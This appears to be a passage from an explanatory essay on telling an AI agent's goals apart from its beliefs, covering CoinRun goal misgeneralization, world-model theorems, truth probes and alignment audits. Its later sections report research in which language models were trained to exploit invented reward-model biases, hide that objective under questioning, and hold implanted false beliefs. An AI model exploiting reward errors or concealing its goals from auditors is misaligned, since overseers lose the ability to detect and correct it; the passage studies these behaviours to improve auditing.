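The theorems concern behavior alone, so an observer may do better by examining how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. The two desires are opposites in this hand, but each comes with a belief that leads her to call.

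Now suppose Alice is a computer program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who reads the code can tell which Alice wants money, provided the variable labeled as her chance of winning really represents that chance. Brains and neural networks have no such labels, so an observer has to work out what their internal states represent before using them as evidence.

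Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to do this with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model told to reach a goal square on a grid. They trained a classifier on the model's internal activity to reconstruct its map of the grid, including the model's own position, the goal and the walls. The classifier got about 70 percent of the squares right. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Many of the errors may therefore have come from a false belief about the grid rather than a lack of interest in the goal.

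This kind of evidence could help decide between explanations that fit the behavior equally well, but it is still weak. With only four possible moves, some wrong moves would match the reconstructed map by chance. Altering the activity in single layers of the network didn't change the model's moves, so the researchers couldn't show that the map was guiding them. They also assumed that the model's goal was the one in their instructions. In another test they added a key that opened nothing, and the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs. They suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That could mean it was drawn to keys or thought it needed one, and a map of the grid can't show which.

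### Where the agent came from

An agent's origin also limits what it is likely to want. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) write that knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions often lets us predict the third. Because animals evolved, we can be fairly sure that they want to eat, escape, fight and mate, and we can use this to infer their beliefs from what they do.

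Language models have no such history, and researchers disagree about what drives them, if anything does. Smith and colleagues therefore think that two parts of the triad are often missing. They compare saying that a model's goal is to reduce its training error to saying that an animal's goal is to pass on its genes. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but few animals think about their genes. Developers know what they rewarded, but a system can earn high rewards in training while pursuing any of several goals. A record of its rewards therefore narrows down the possible goals without identifying a single one.

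## The CoinRun agent: a wrong goal or a wrong belief?

CoinRun is a simple video game for testing how well a trained system copes with levels it hasn't seen before. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a character that starts at the far left of each level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching the obstacles. The coin is the only source of reward, so a system that learns to get the coin earns the same rewards as one that learns to reach the right-hand end, as long as the coin stays there.

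In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, then put the coin at a random point in each level. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, but it usually ignored the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but seems to pursue a different goal from the one they rewarded. If an agent dies or gets stuck instead, that is a failure of capability.

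Researchers have often returned to the experiment, though it is several years old and its agent is tiny by current standards. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. They compared it with a simple program that only moves right, sometimes jumping, and with two agents trained by their own method.

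| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that only moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| New method, without human help | 65.4% |
| New method, with one answer from a person | 71.7% |

The program gets so many coins because the coin often lies in its path. Armstrong and colleagues think the standard agent does slightly better only because it avoids monsters and doesn't get stuck. In one level it kept jumping at the end wall while the coin was in plain view behind it. Their own method uses new levels, without any reward, to generate two guesses about what earned the reward in training, the coin or the end of the level. A person can then say which is right. Even with this help the agent missed 28 percent of the coins, so missing a coin is not good evidence by itself that an agent doesn't want it. The method is proprietary, so these results are hard for others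 to check.

A much simpler remedy is to vary the coin's position during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it randomly in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and that more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin could lie anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. Variation was less effective in a maze game in which a mouse looks for cheese. Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in the upper right corner during training, and the mouse kept favoring that corner until they spread the cheese over quite a large area.

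*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the danger in terms of "distinguishing" levels, where the true goal and its stand-in call for different behavior. The risk is greatest when such levels are very rare in training, and the consequences are worst when they are common after deployment. The paper proposes training the agent to keep its worst-case regret low, which gives the rare distinguishing levels more influence on training.

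### Two explanations of the same run

The name "goal misgeneralization" implies that the agent wants the wrong thing. But the agent could instead want the coin and be wrong about where it is. After 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, it would have good reason to expect the coin there.

Langosco and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that such an agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere". That would also be a false belief, but about what the agent is looking at. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) describes a similar case in the game Minecraft. When the researchers made a villager in brown clothes stand still under some leaves, a trained agent took him for a tree and attacked him, often killing him. The paper classifies this as goal misgeneralization, but an agent that is trying to chop down a tree and hits a villager by mistake has the right goal and a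 false belief.

Here is what each explanation predicts for the CoinRun agent.

| Test | It wants to reach the end | It wants the coin and expects it at the end | It wants the coin but recognizes it only beside a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is in plain view halfway | It runs past | It takes the coin | It runs past |
| The coin is beside a similar wall halfway | It runs past | It takes the coin | It takes the coin |
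| There is no coin at the end, and it can remember this | It goes to the end of later levels too | It starts looking elsewhere | It starts looking at other walls |

The agent often runs past a visible coin, which counts against the idea that it merely has a mistaken expectation. Someone who expects to find her keys in the kitchen will still pick them up if she sees them in the hall. But the agent could be running past the coin because it is indifferent to coins or because it fails to recognize this one. The second test in the table would help decide between these explanations, provided the agent had shown that it could tell the two walls apart.

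The third test won't work on this agent because it has no memory. It chooses each move from a single image of the game, so it can't remember that the previous level had no coin at the end. Training it further on the new levels wouldn't distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong belief either, because rewards would change the network's behavior whether they corrected a false belief or gave it a new goal. The result with coins in the last fifth of the level is a little more informative. If training had only taught the agent to expect coins in that part of the level, we would not expect it to collect coins near the start.

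Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose that an agent intends an outcome, roughly, if it would act differently once something else guaranteed that outcome. Alice, for example, waters her plants to make them grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were sure to grow anyway. Ward and colleagues apply this test to CoinRun. When the coin is directly in front of the agent, so that the agent is sure to get it, the standard agent still heads for the end of the level, while an agent trained with coins in many places changes course. They conclude that the standard agent never intended to get the coin.

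This is a good test of Alice, because she can see that her plants will grow. It works less well on the CoinRun agent, since an agent that didn't recognize the coin would behave in the same way. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the observer and the agent share an understanding of the situation. This mattered when they asked GPT-4, a language model, to translate French instructions for making an explosive. It translated them, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, which he named. Perhaps GPT-4 didn't connect the instructions with an explosive until it saw the name, or perhaps it knew all along and the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Ward and colleagues accept that either is possible, so the refusal could come from a corrected belief or from a change in the model's goals.

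### Inside the network

Langosco and colleagues also tested how the agent's network responds to the coin. The network has two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the game, some with a coin and some without. Its estimates were much higher near the end of a level, but the coin made no clear difference.

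Even a direct look at the network's "values" doesn't separate belief from desire. The critic's estimate could show that the agent values the end of the level, but it is also a prediction, which can be true or false. Rewards did come at the end in training, and a critic that falsely predicts a reward there will give the same number as one that, in some sense, likes being there.

The actor's behavior also doesn't match the critic's estimates. In some levels, the researchers let the character pass through the end wall. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but all 114 times the actor reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. If the agent as a whole had expected a coin beside the wall, it would have had a reason to stop there. The actor seems to have learned only to go right, which makes it difficult to attribute a single goal or a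 single expectation to the whole network.

In other experiments, an apparent desire depended on how a network recognized objects. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to find a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, as if it cared more about color than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traced such preferences to the color channel of the image that a network happened to use to detect its target. Retraining the same network from a different random starting point could change the preference.

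*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) altered a network's internal activity. The researchers compared its activity in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it. When they subtracted the difference, the agent ignored the cheese. The subtraction more likely removed the information that there was cheese in that place than the agent's desire for cheese, because it worked in other mazes only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. A desire for cheese shouldn't depend so closely on where the cheese is.

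### Whether such an agent has beliefs

The CoinRun agent must have internal states that track platforms and monsters, or it couldn't avoid falling or being hit. It is much less clear whether any state represents the coin as being at the end of the level. A tendency to go right would produce the same runs, and nobody has found a separate expectation about where the coin is.

Langosco and colleagues use a formal test to distinguish agents from mere reflexes. It compares the explanation that something was pursuing a goal with the explanation that it was following fixed rules for reacting to whatever was in front of it. They tried the test on paths they had constructed themselves on a 20-by-20 grid. For paths leading to where the goal used to be, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced them. Because the only goals on the test's list were places to reach, it could identify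 an agent that wanted to get to the old location, but not one that wanted the goal and was wrong about where it was.

Whether the CoinRun agent has a wrong belief also depends on how broadly we use the word "belief". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the meaning of "world model" is still ambiguous, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. In that sense the CoinRun agent has a model in which going right leads to reward, but this only redescribes its behavior and doesn't help explain it. The most cautious conclusion is that the agent learned to go right. The evidence doesn't yet support saying that it wants to reach the end or that it expects a coin there.

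### What an agent needs to know when things change

The CoinRun agent did badly when one feature of its levels changed. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent would have to know to do well whatever changed. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a new ward, where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She has to decide which patients are most at risk without experimenting on them. To do this well, she must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases are related to the symptoms.

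Their theorem makes four main assumptions:

1. The observer knows the agent's utility function.
2. The agent's decision affects how well it does but doesn't change its environment. Diagnosing a patient fits this description, but playing CoinRun doesn't.
3. Some changes in the environment alter which decision is best.
4. The agent knows what has changed, and decides well after a very wide range of changes, including random mixtures of them.

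If the agent always makes the best decision, its decisions reveal a complete causal model of everything that affects its utility, except in a few finely tuned environments. Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also show that an agent whose regret never exceeds some amount *δ* reveals an approximate model. When *δ* is small, the model's possible error grows in proportion to it, and the model may leave out weak causal links. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work has extended part of this result to decisions that do change the environment.

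The proof looks for the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose we want to know how likely Maria thinks it is to rain on an ordinary day. If her utilities are those of the walker who put the chance of rain at 0.4, she should take an umbrella whenever that chance is above 1/4. Now imagine that we can control the weather. We make it rain with probability *q*, otherwise leave the weather alone, and tell her what *q* is. If she thinks the ordinary chance of rain is *p*, the total chance is *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*. We raise *q* until she picks up the umbrella. If she does so at *q* = 1/6, then:

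1/6 + (5/6) × *p* = 1/4, so *p* = 0.1

With many such mixtures, Richens and Everitt can recover the relations among many variables, including some that the agent never observes directly.

But we can calculate Maria's belief only because we already know what she wants. Suppose we wrongly think she takes an umbrella only when rain is more likely than not. Then the right-hand side of the equation is 1/2, and we conclude that she puts the ordinary chance of rain at 0.4.

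We could check our assumption by deciding the weather entirely by lottery and seeing what chance of rain makes her take the umbrella. This resembles the imaginary lotteries that Karni and Schmeidler proposed for Mr. Smith. We would find the threshold of 1/4 only if she believed what we told her about the lottery, so we would have to assume something about her beliefs to learn what she wants.

Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can use it to find good decisions for any utility function that depends on the environment. An accurate model therefore doesn't show what the agent wants. A CoinRun player that knew exactly how the game worked could use that knowledge to get the coin or to avoid it.

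### A model that comes out of an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) vary the agent's goal instead of its environment. Each goal is an instruction, such as to go to the kitchen and then turn on the dishwasher, and its depth is the number of steps it contains. They assume that, for every goal up to some depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance, where *δ* is its failure rate. They don't assume that the agent is rational. The environment must have a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and the probabilities of moving between them must stay the same over time. The agent must also be able to see which state it is in.

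Under these assumptions, an observer can work out from the agent's policy how likely each action is to lead to each result. If the true probability is *P*, the error is at most:

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

For example, if *P* is 0.5 and the failure rate is 10 percent, the error is at most about 0.11 when the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and at most about 0.03 when it can handle goals of 501 steps. Even with a failure rate of 50 percent, the error for 51-step goals is at most about 0.14.

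To extract the model, the observer gives the agent a choice of goals. For example, the agent might have a lever that sometimes opens a door. Before pulling it ten times, the agent chooses one of two goals, either that the door opens at most *r* times or that it opens more than *r* times. A capable agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. When *r* is 0, that is the second goal, but as *r* rises, the agent eventually switches to the first. If the door really opens on 70 percent of pulls, an ideal agent switches when *r* reaches 7, from which the observer can infer that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred pulls, the range would be only about one percentage point wide.

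Richens and colleagues tried a version of this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. But an agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need such a model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

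The theorem covers only agents that can see the whole state of their environment, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result. The theorem also shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues say they can't draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows.

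The observer recovers a model of the real environment, which may not be how the agent sees it. Richens and colleagues therefore suggest assuming instead that the agent does well by the standards of its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, even if it is false. This comes much closer to reading an agent's beliefs, but it assumes that the agent has a model, acts consistently with it and pursues the goals it receives. If the agent dislikes the noise of the door, for example, it may try to keep the door shut even when this is less likely to succeed, and the observer will wrongly conclude that it thinks the lever seldom works.

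Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a model. Their method infers the model from a policy and a goal. None of the three recovers both a goal and a model from a policy alone. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this is impossible without further assumptions.

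### What this adds to Law's argument

The theorems formalize an idea much like Law's, that false beliefs fail in new situations. For a given goal, an agent that succeeds in more varied situations, or at longer tasks, must have a policy containing more accurate information about the world.

However, Law asked whether some strange set of desires could make up for false beliefs, and the theorems don't directly settle that. They measure success by a goal that the observer chooses. If we choose survival, they imply that a Paul who nearly always survived, however his surroundings changed, would have a policy containing accurate information about tigers, whatever he wanted. But that information might not be in his beliefs. If he had a separate craving for each useful act, as Law's backward reasoner might, his policy would contain the same information even though his beliefs were false.

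An observer also can't use the theorems to detect a mistake that never affects behavior, so they would extract the same model from Plantinga's tribe as from us. The model would correctly show that tigers injure people who stay near them, but not whether the tribe thinks of tigers as animals or as demons.

The theorems also apply only to agents that do nearly as well as possible after every change in their surroundings. No animal does this well, and the CoinRun agent fails after one change. Its failure doesn't show whether it has a false model or uses an accurate one for another purpose.

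### If the goal is uncertain too

Bellot and colleagues measure how much an observer loses by knowing less about an AI's beliefs and goals. They return to the medical AI that chooses between two treatments, and ask how it would compare them if a second drug fixed the patients' blood pressure. The table shows how much better or worse the AI might consider treatment B than treatment A. A difference of 1 means one treatment always works and the other never does.

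| What the observer assumes about the AI | B could be worse than A by as much as | B could be better than A by as much as |
|---|---|---|
| It wants patients to recover, and correctly predicts results for its usual patients | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| The same, but its predictions may be slightly wrong | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| It predicts correctly but has its own measure of health, which agrees at least 90 percent of the time when a patient is healthy | 0.64 | 0.82 |
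| The same, but nobody knows how its measure relates to health | 1 | 1 |

If the observer knows the AI's goal but the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, the range is as wide as in the last row. So complete uncertainty about either the goal or the change makes the AI's past choices useless for predicting its new choice.

CoinRun's designers knew what they had rewarded, but they couldn't infer the agent's goal from that alone. Friedl and colleagues, who include both Richens and Everitt, point out that the 2024 theorem takes the agent's utility function as given. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both in every training situation. CoinRun is a clear example because the coin was always at the end of the level during training. They prove that if a training method could produce any of the agents that do well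 in an ambiguous environment, it could produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

This result follows almost directly from the definitions, and it doesn't show how often the wrong goal will emerge. Real training methods favor some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a stand-in when it is simpler than the true goal or easier to achieve regularly. Their results also show that a little variation can remove much of the ambiguity, at least when the researchers know which feature to vary.

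Friedl and colleagues are mainly interested in whether developers can train a system to report its beliefs honestly. Suppose they train one to say whether computer code is correct, using the verdicts of a human engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. The system might learn to say whether the code is correct, or to say what the engineer would think. Nobody could tell which it had learned until it was given code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. If it then called the code correct, it might have missed the flaw, or it might have found the flaw and said what the engineer would have said. Unlike the CoinRun agent, this system can answer questions, but its answers are also behavior that we have to interpret.

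## The model that added chocolate to recipes: false beliefs and a goal installed on purpose

We can't check interpretations of the CoinRun agent because nobody knows what it wanted or expected. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, avoided this problem by installing the beliefs and the goal in a model. They taught a language model that the systems scoring its answers have odd preferences, such as for chocolate in recipes, and trained it to satisfy those preferences. The model began adding chocolate to dishes that don't call for it. Other researchers, who knew nothing about the goal, then tried to identify it.

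The answers are scored by reward models, which learn to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Developers train the language model to write answers that score well. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the language model can learn to exploit them. This happens in practice and is one reason language models flatter their users.

### Installing the pair

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. They trained it in three steps:

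1. To install the beliefs, they trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models. In these documents, reward models prefer recipes with chocolate and answers about sports that ask for the user's favorite teams.
2. To install the goal, they had the model write six answers to each of many ordinary prompts, four of them under an instruction to get the highest possible score. They counted how many of the biases each answer satisfied, then trained the model to favor the two best answers over the two worst.
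3. To hide the goal, they had another AI system question the model, and trained it to favor answers that kept the secret over answers that gave it away.

Marks and colleagues used a different training method in the second step, but the plan was the same. The model's beliefs about reward model biases are false of real reward models. However, the researchers scored answers by these biases in the second step, so adding chocolate was a way for this model to get a high score.

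Before the third step, the model often admitted what it was doing. It told one user that its film recommendations came from a bias in reward models, and that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit such things. A model that believed this and wanted a high score above all else would not have mentioned the bias. So the goal was probably still weak, or the model wasn't applying everything it had learned to the answer it was writing.

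After the third step, the model almost never confessed. When the same user asked about the recommendations, it called them valuable suggestions. That answer implies a more ordinary desire and belief, namely that the model wants to help and believes people welcome such suggestions. Either pair would lead it to recommend films.

### One goal or dozens of habits

A model that adds chocolate to recipes and recommends films might want high scores and have many beliefs about how to get them, or it might have a separate habit for each reward it received. To find out which, Sheshadri and colleagues held out five biases. The documents in the first step described all five, but the researchers removed every second-step example that seemed to involve one. If the model had learned only rewarded habits, these five shouldn't be among them.

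The researchers then wrote 100 prompts for each of ten biases, five that had been rewarded in training and five that had not. The second step had made the model exploit both kinds more often, which suggests it hadn't just learned a separate habit for each bias. A third explanation is that the model had learned to do whatever the documents described. It already exploited some of the unrewarded biases after training on the documents, before it was trained to seek high scores, which fits this explanation.

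Another test helps separate the second and third explanations from the first. The researchers showed the model several news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points. In some versions reward models had the preference, and in others someone else did, such as a mathematician. The researchers then asked the model about an unrelated article.

| Preference | It wants high scores | It has a habit for each reward | It does what the documents described |
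|---|---|---|---|
| In the documents, and rewarded | It satisfies it | It satisfies it | It satisfies it |
| In the documents, never rewarded | It satisfies it | It ignores it | It satisfies it |
| New, and held by reward models | It satisfies it | It ignores it | It ignores it |
| New, and held by a mathematician | It ignores it | It ignores it | It ignores it |

This is close to an ideal test for a belief-desire pair, because the experimenter supplies a new means-end belief and only a model that already has the goal has a reason to act on it. In the original model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku, training widened the gap between the last two rows by 11 percentage points. In the Llama model the gap grew only slightly, and the increase could easily be due to chance. This is some evidence that the original model had a single goal, but the Llama model may have learned something closer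 to the last column.

The result for unrewarded biases also depends on the training method. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to imitate high-scoring answers, it exploited the unrewarded biases less than it had after the first step. They suspect their filter missed some answers in which the model could have exploited one of these biases but didn't, and that imitating those answers taught it not to exploit them.

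### The blind audit

Marks and colleagues gave the original model to four teams. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three of them received the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the network behaves) and a sample of its training data. Those three found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

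This fits the earlier theorems about the limits of behavioral evidence. A team with the training data can search it for "chocolate" and find documents that describe the belief.

Marks and colleagues also got hints from the model's output. Having it write the user's side of a conversation revealed something about the biases in 1.2 percent of samples, and having it continue a text about an assistant that behaves strangely did so in 11.4 percent. Neither method worked on the Llama model after it had learned to conceal its goal.

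A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that can start afresh each time. It solved the same audit in 13 percent of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. As with the human teams, access mattered, and the most useful tools were those that searched the training data and examined the model's internal activity. The researchers developed the investigator on this same audit, so it may do worse on others.

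### Implanted facts

The chocolate experiment assumes that a model comes to believe what it reads in invented documents. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 24 false claims. They included plausible claims, such as Indonesia having withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries, and absurd ones, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

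One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Suppose a model writes a program that sets a smart oven to 450°F to bake a cake. Two different combinations of belief and desire could produce that same program. The model may believe that 450°F is the right temperature and want the cake to turn out well. Or it may know that 450°F is too hot, but want to go along with someone who said otherwise.

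Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting a claim in a model. They put it in the model's instructions, using the most persuasive of 20 versions. They changed the model's weights directly to replace one association with another. And they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They first tested whether the model used the claim in related work. For the cake claim, the tasks were writing the oven program, answering questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimating what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Models given the claim as an instruction usually applied it, and so did models trained on documents, except in some tasks that involved the most absurd claims. Changing the weights directly seldom worked.

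They then challenged the model by telling it that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, asking it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and having another AI system argue against the claim for four turns. Models that had only received an instruction often gave up the claim. Models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to convert the other system. Giving them more time to think made little difference, and they gave up the claim in at most 10 percent of their written reasoning.

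These challenges help because they change what the model is trying to do, so a model that was only going along with its instructions now has a reason to give its own view. But the test works only if the model is trying to comply. The chocolate model had learned to keep its secret under questioning, and a model that had learned to defend a claim it disbelieved would pass the test as if it believed it.

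Sometimes there may be no simple answer to whether the model believes the claim. The model trained on the false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

The probability that the original model gave to a false claim accounted for around 60 percent of the variation in how well training on documents worked, on most measures. Slocum and colleagues also added a notice to each document saying it was written to make language models believe something false, but this weakened the model's belief only in the absurd claims. When they instead trained the model on conversations that instructed it to pretend the claim was true, it stopped treating the claim as true once the instruction was removed. Training a model to act on a false claim can therefore leave its beliefs unchanged if it has another reason to act that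 way.

### Probes and what they find

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain why the methods used on people don't carry over well to language models. A decision theorist could offer Mr. Smith $100 if his wife lived. A language model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about it. But researchers can see all of a model's internal activity and change any part of it, which nobody can do with Mr. Smith.

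A common way to use this access is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Researchers give the model many statements they know to be true or false, record the activity each one produces, and train the probe to classify the statements as true or false using only that activity. If the probe also works on new statements, the activity must contain some information that correlates with truth.

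Slocum and colleagues trained such probes on 200 true and false answers to questions about ordinary facts, then applied them to the implanted claims. They counted a success only if the probe classified the false claim as true and the correct one as false. Training on documents did well by this measure, except with the most absurd claims. So did instructing the model, even though instructed models often abandoned the claim when challenged. Perhaps these models believed the claim until someone questioned it, or perhaps the probe was detecting what counted as true in the conversation, regardless of what the model would say on reflection.

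Herrmann and Levinstein raise this objection to probes in general. Researchers can train a probe only on statements whose truth is well settled, and these statements share other properties. For example, most are easy to verify online, and most Westerners believe them. A probe that detects one of these properties will score the same as a probe that detects what the model takes to be true.

In earlier work, the two philosophers had found a case of this. Other researchers had trained a probe on statements without negations, and it was more than 80 percent accurate on common facts. When the philosophers added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, about what guessing would achieve, so the probe hadn't found belief.

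They propose four standards for calling an internal state a belief. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model should know | It marks "Paris is in France" as false |
| Coherence | It roughly obeys logic, and rewording a claim doesn't change it | It marks "penguins can fly" and "penguins cannot fly" as both true |
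| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works for different subjects | A probe that works for cities fails for plants |
| Use | The model relies on it in deciding what to write | Changing it never affects the model's answers |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because they want beliefs to explain why language models succeed at so much, and because an interpreter needs a starting assumption. Someone learning an unknown language, for example, starts by assuming that its speakers are right about whether it is raining. But this would be a poor starting point for interpreting Plantinga's tribe, whose beliefs are nearly all false and still explain its success.

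A stricter test by Slocum and colleagues shows that even a good probe is hard to interpret. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, then trained new probes to find any difference between false and true statements. These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods. But in the two most plausible groups, they missed all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. For the claims they missed, the probes found no difference between the implanted belief and real knowledge.

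That doesn't mean the model disbelieved the others. The researchers found that one probe responded partly to how normal a statement seemed. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have picked up on that.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

The standard of use matters most here because a belief is supposed to guide action. A probe alone can't show that a network meets this standard. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) illustrates this with networks that predict legal moves in a board game. A probe that recovers the position of the pieces shows that the network contains this information. If researchers then alter the network's internal record of the board without changing the list of past moves, and the predicted moves change to fit the altered board, that is strong evidence that the network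 uses the record.

Herrmann and Levinstein suggest how to do the same with a belief about umbrellas. A user who doesn't want to get wet asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push the internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that state.

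The example works because the user's question supplies the goal. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that, in general, true beliefs help both a model that wants to tell the truth and one that wants to deceive, but the two will use them very differently. So even a researcher who can look inside a model needs some idea of what it is trying to do.

*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) gives an example of what internal evidence can still add. Language models sometimes answer the literal words of a message and miss what the sender wanted. The paper used probes and found the sender's intention represented in all six models tested, including the three that by default failed to act on it. If the probes are right, those three had a correct belief about the user but lacked a sufficient tendency to act on it. No one could have distinguished this from a misunderstanding by reading their answers alone.

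### Reading goals as well as beliefs

Researchers have made less progress in detecting language models' goals. One difficulty is that they can train a truth probe on statements they know to be true or false, but they have no similar list of things they know a model wants.

In the chocolate experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues already knew which goal they had installed. They examined the Llama model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate components. One component became active when the model recommended a film, used needless decimal places, urged people to vote or read the invented documents about reward models. This would be expected if these different acts served one goal, but also if the model merely recognized them all as things from the documents. In addition, the same component responded mostly to chemistry and other technical subjects in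 the original Llama model. The researchers aren't sure that the component would have helped anyone who didn't already know the goal.

Arghal and colleagues, who reconstructed a language model's map of a grid from its activity, also looked for its plans by training probes to predict its moves. After the model had reasoned about the problem, the best probe identified its next move 66 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. For sequences of five or more moves, the probes did better with activity recorded before the reasoning than after it. Such probes help predict what the model will do, but a plan already combines a belief about the grid with a goal, so reading the plan doesn't show which belief and goal produced it.

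*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) tries to read motives more directly. Each prompt gives a model a persona and a scenario and asks it to rate a motive from 1 to 6. Just before the model answers, the researchers record both the rating it is likely to give and a probe's reading of the same motive. The shared timing makes the two easier to compare, but if they disagree, someone still has to decide which to trust. The probe may also be reading the persona's motives rather than any the model has.

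The largest comparison of methods so far is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). It used 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or opposing laws on AI, and each trained not to admit to it. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which had the model continue many different pieces of text, raised this to 58 percent.

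Tools for looking inside the model helped less. With the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but with models given stronger training in concealment, they made the investigator perform slightly worse. One tool, which altered a model's activity to make it more honest, often made models report faults they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

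The investigator also only had to describe the model's behavior, which is easier than separating belief from desire. A model might oppose a law on AI because it thinks the law would do harm, or because it wants AI companies to be free of rules. The investigator would have been right in either case to report that the model opposes such laws.

### Pairs that nobody installed

An investigator's success in finding an installed goal may depend on how researchers installed it. In *AuditBench*, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs, averaged over all its tools, when the models had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training in concealment. It succeeded in 22.2 percent when the models had learned from examples and had the stronger training. Nobody knows which of these installed goals is more like one that arises by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that brief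 training on one subject changes a small, readable part of a network, so a goal that developed gradually during ordinary training may be harder to find.

Slocum and colleagues found that simply asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often led it to mention the implanted claim, probably because the documents had described the claim as surprising. If a model had picked up a false belief from millions of ordinary web pages, those pages wouldn't have described it that way.

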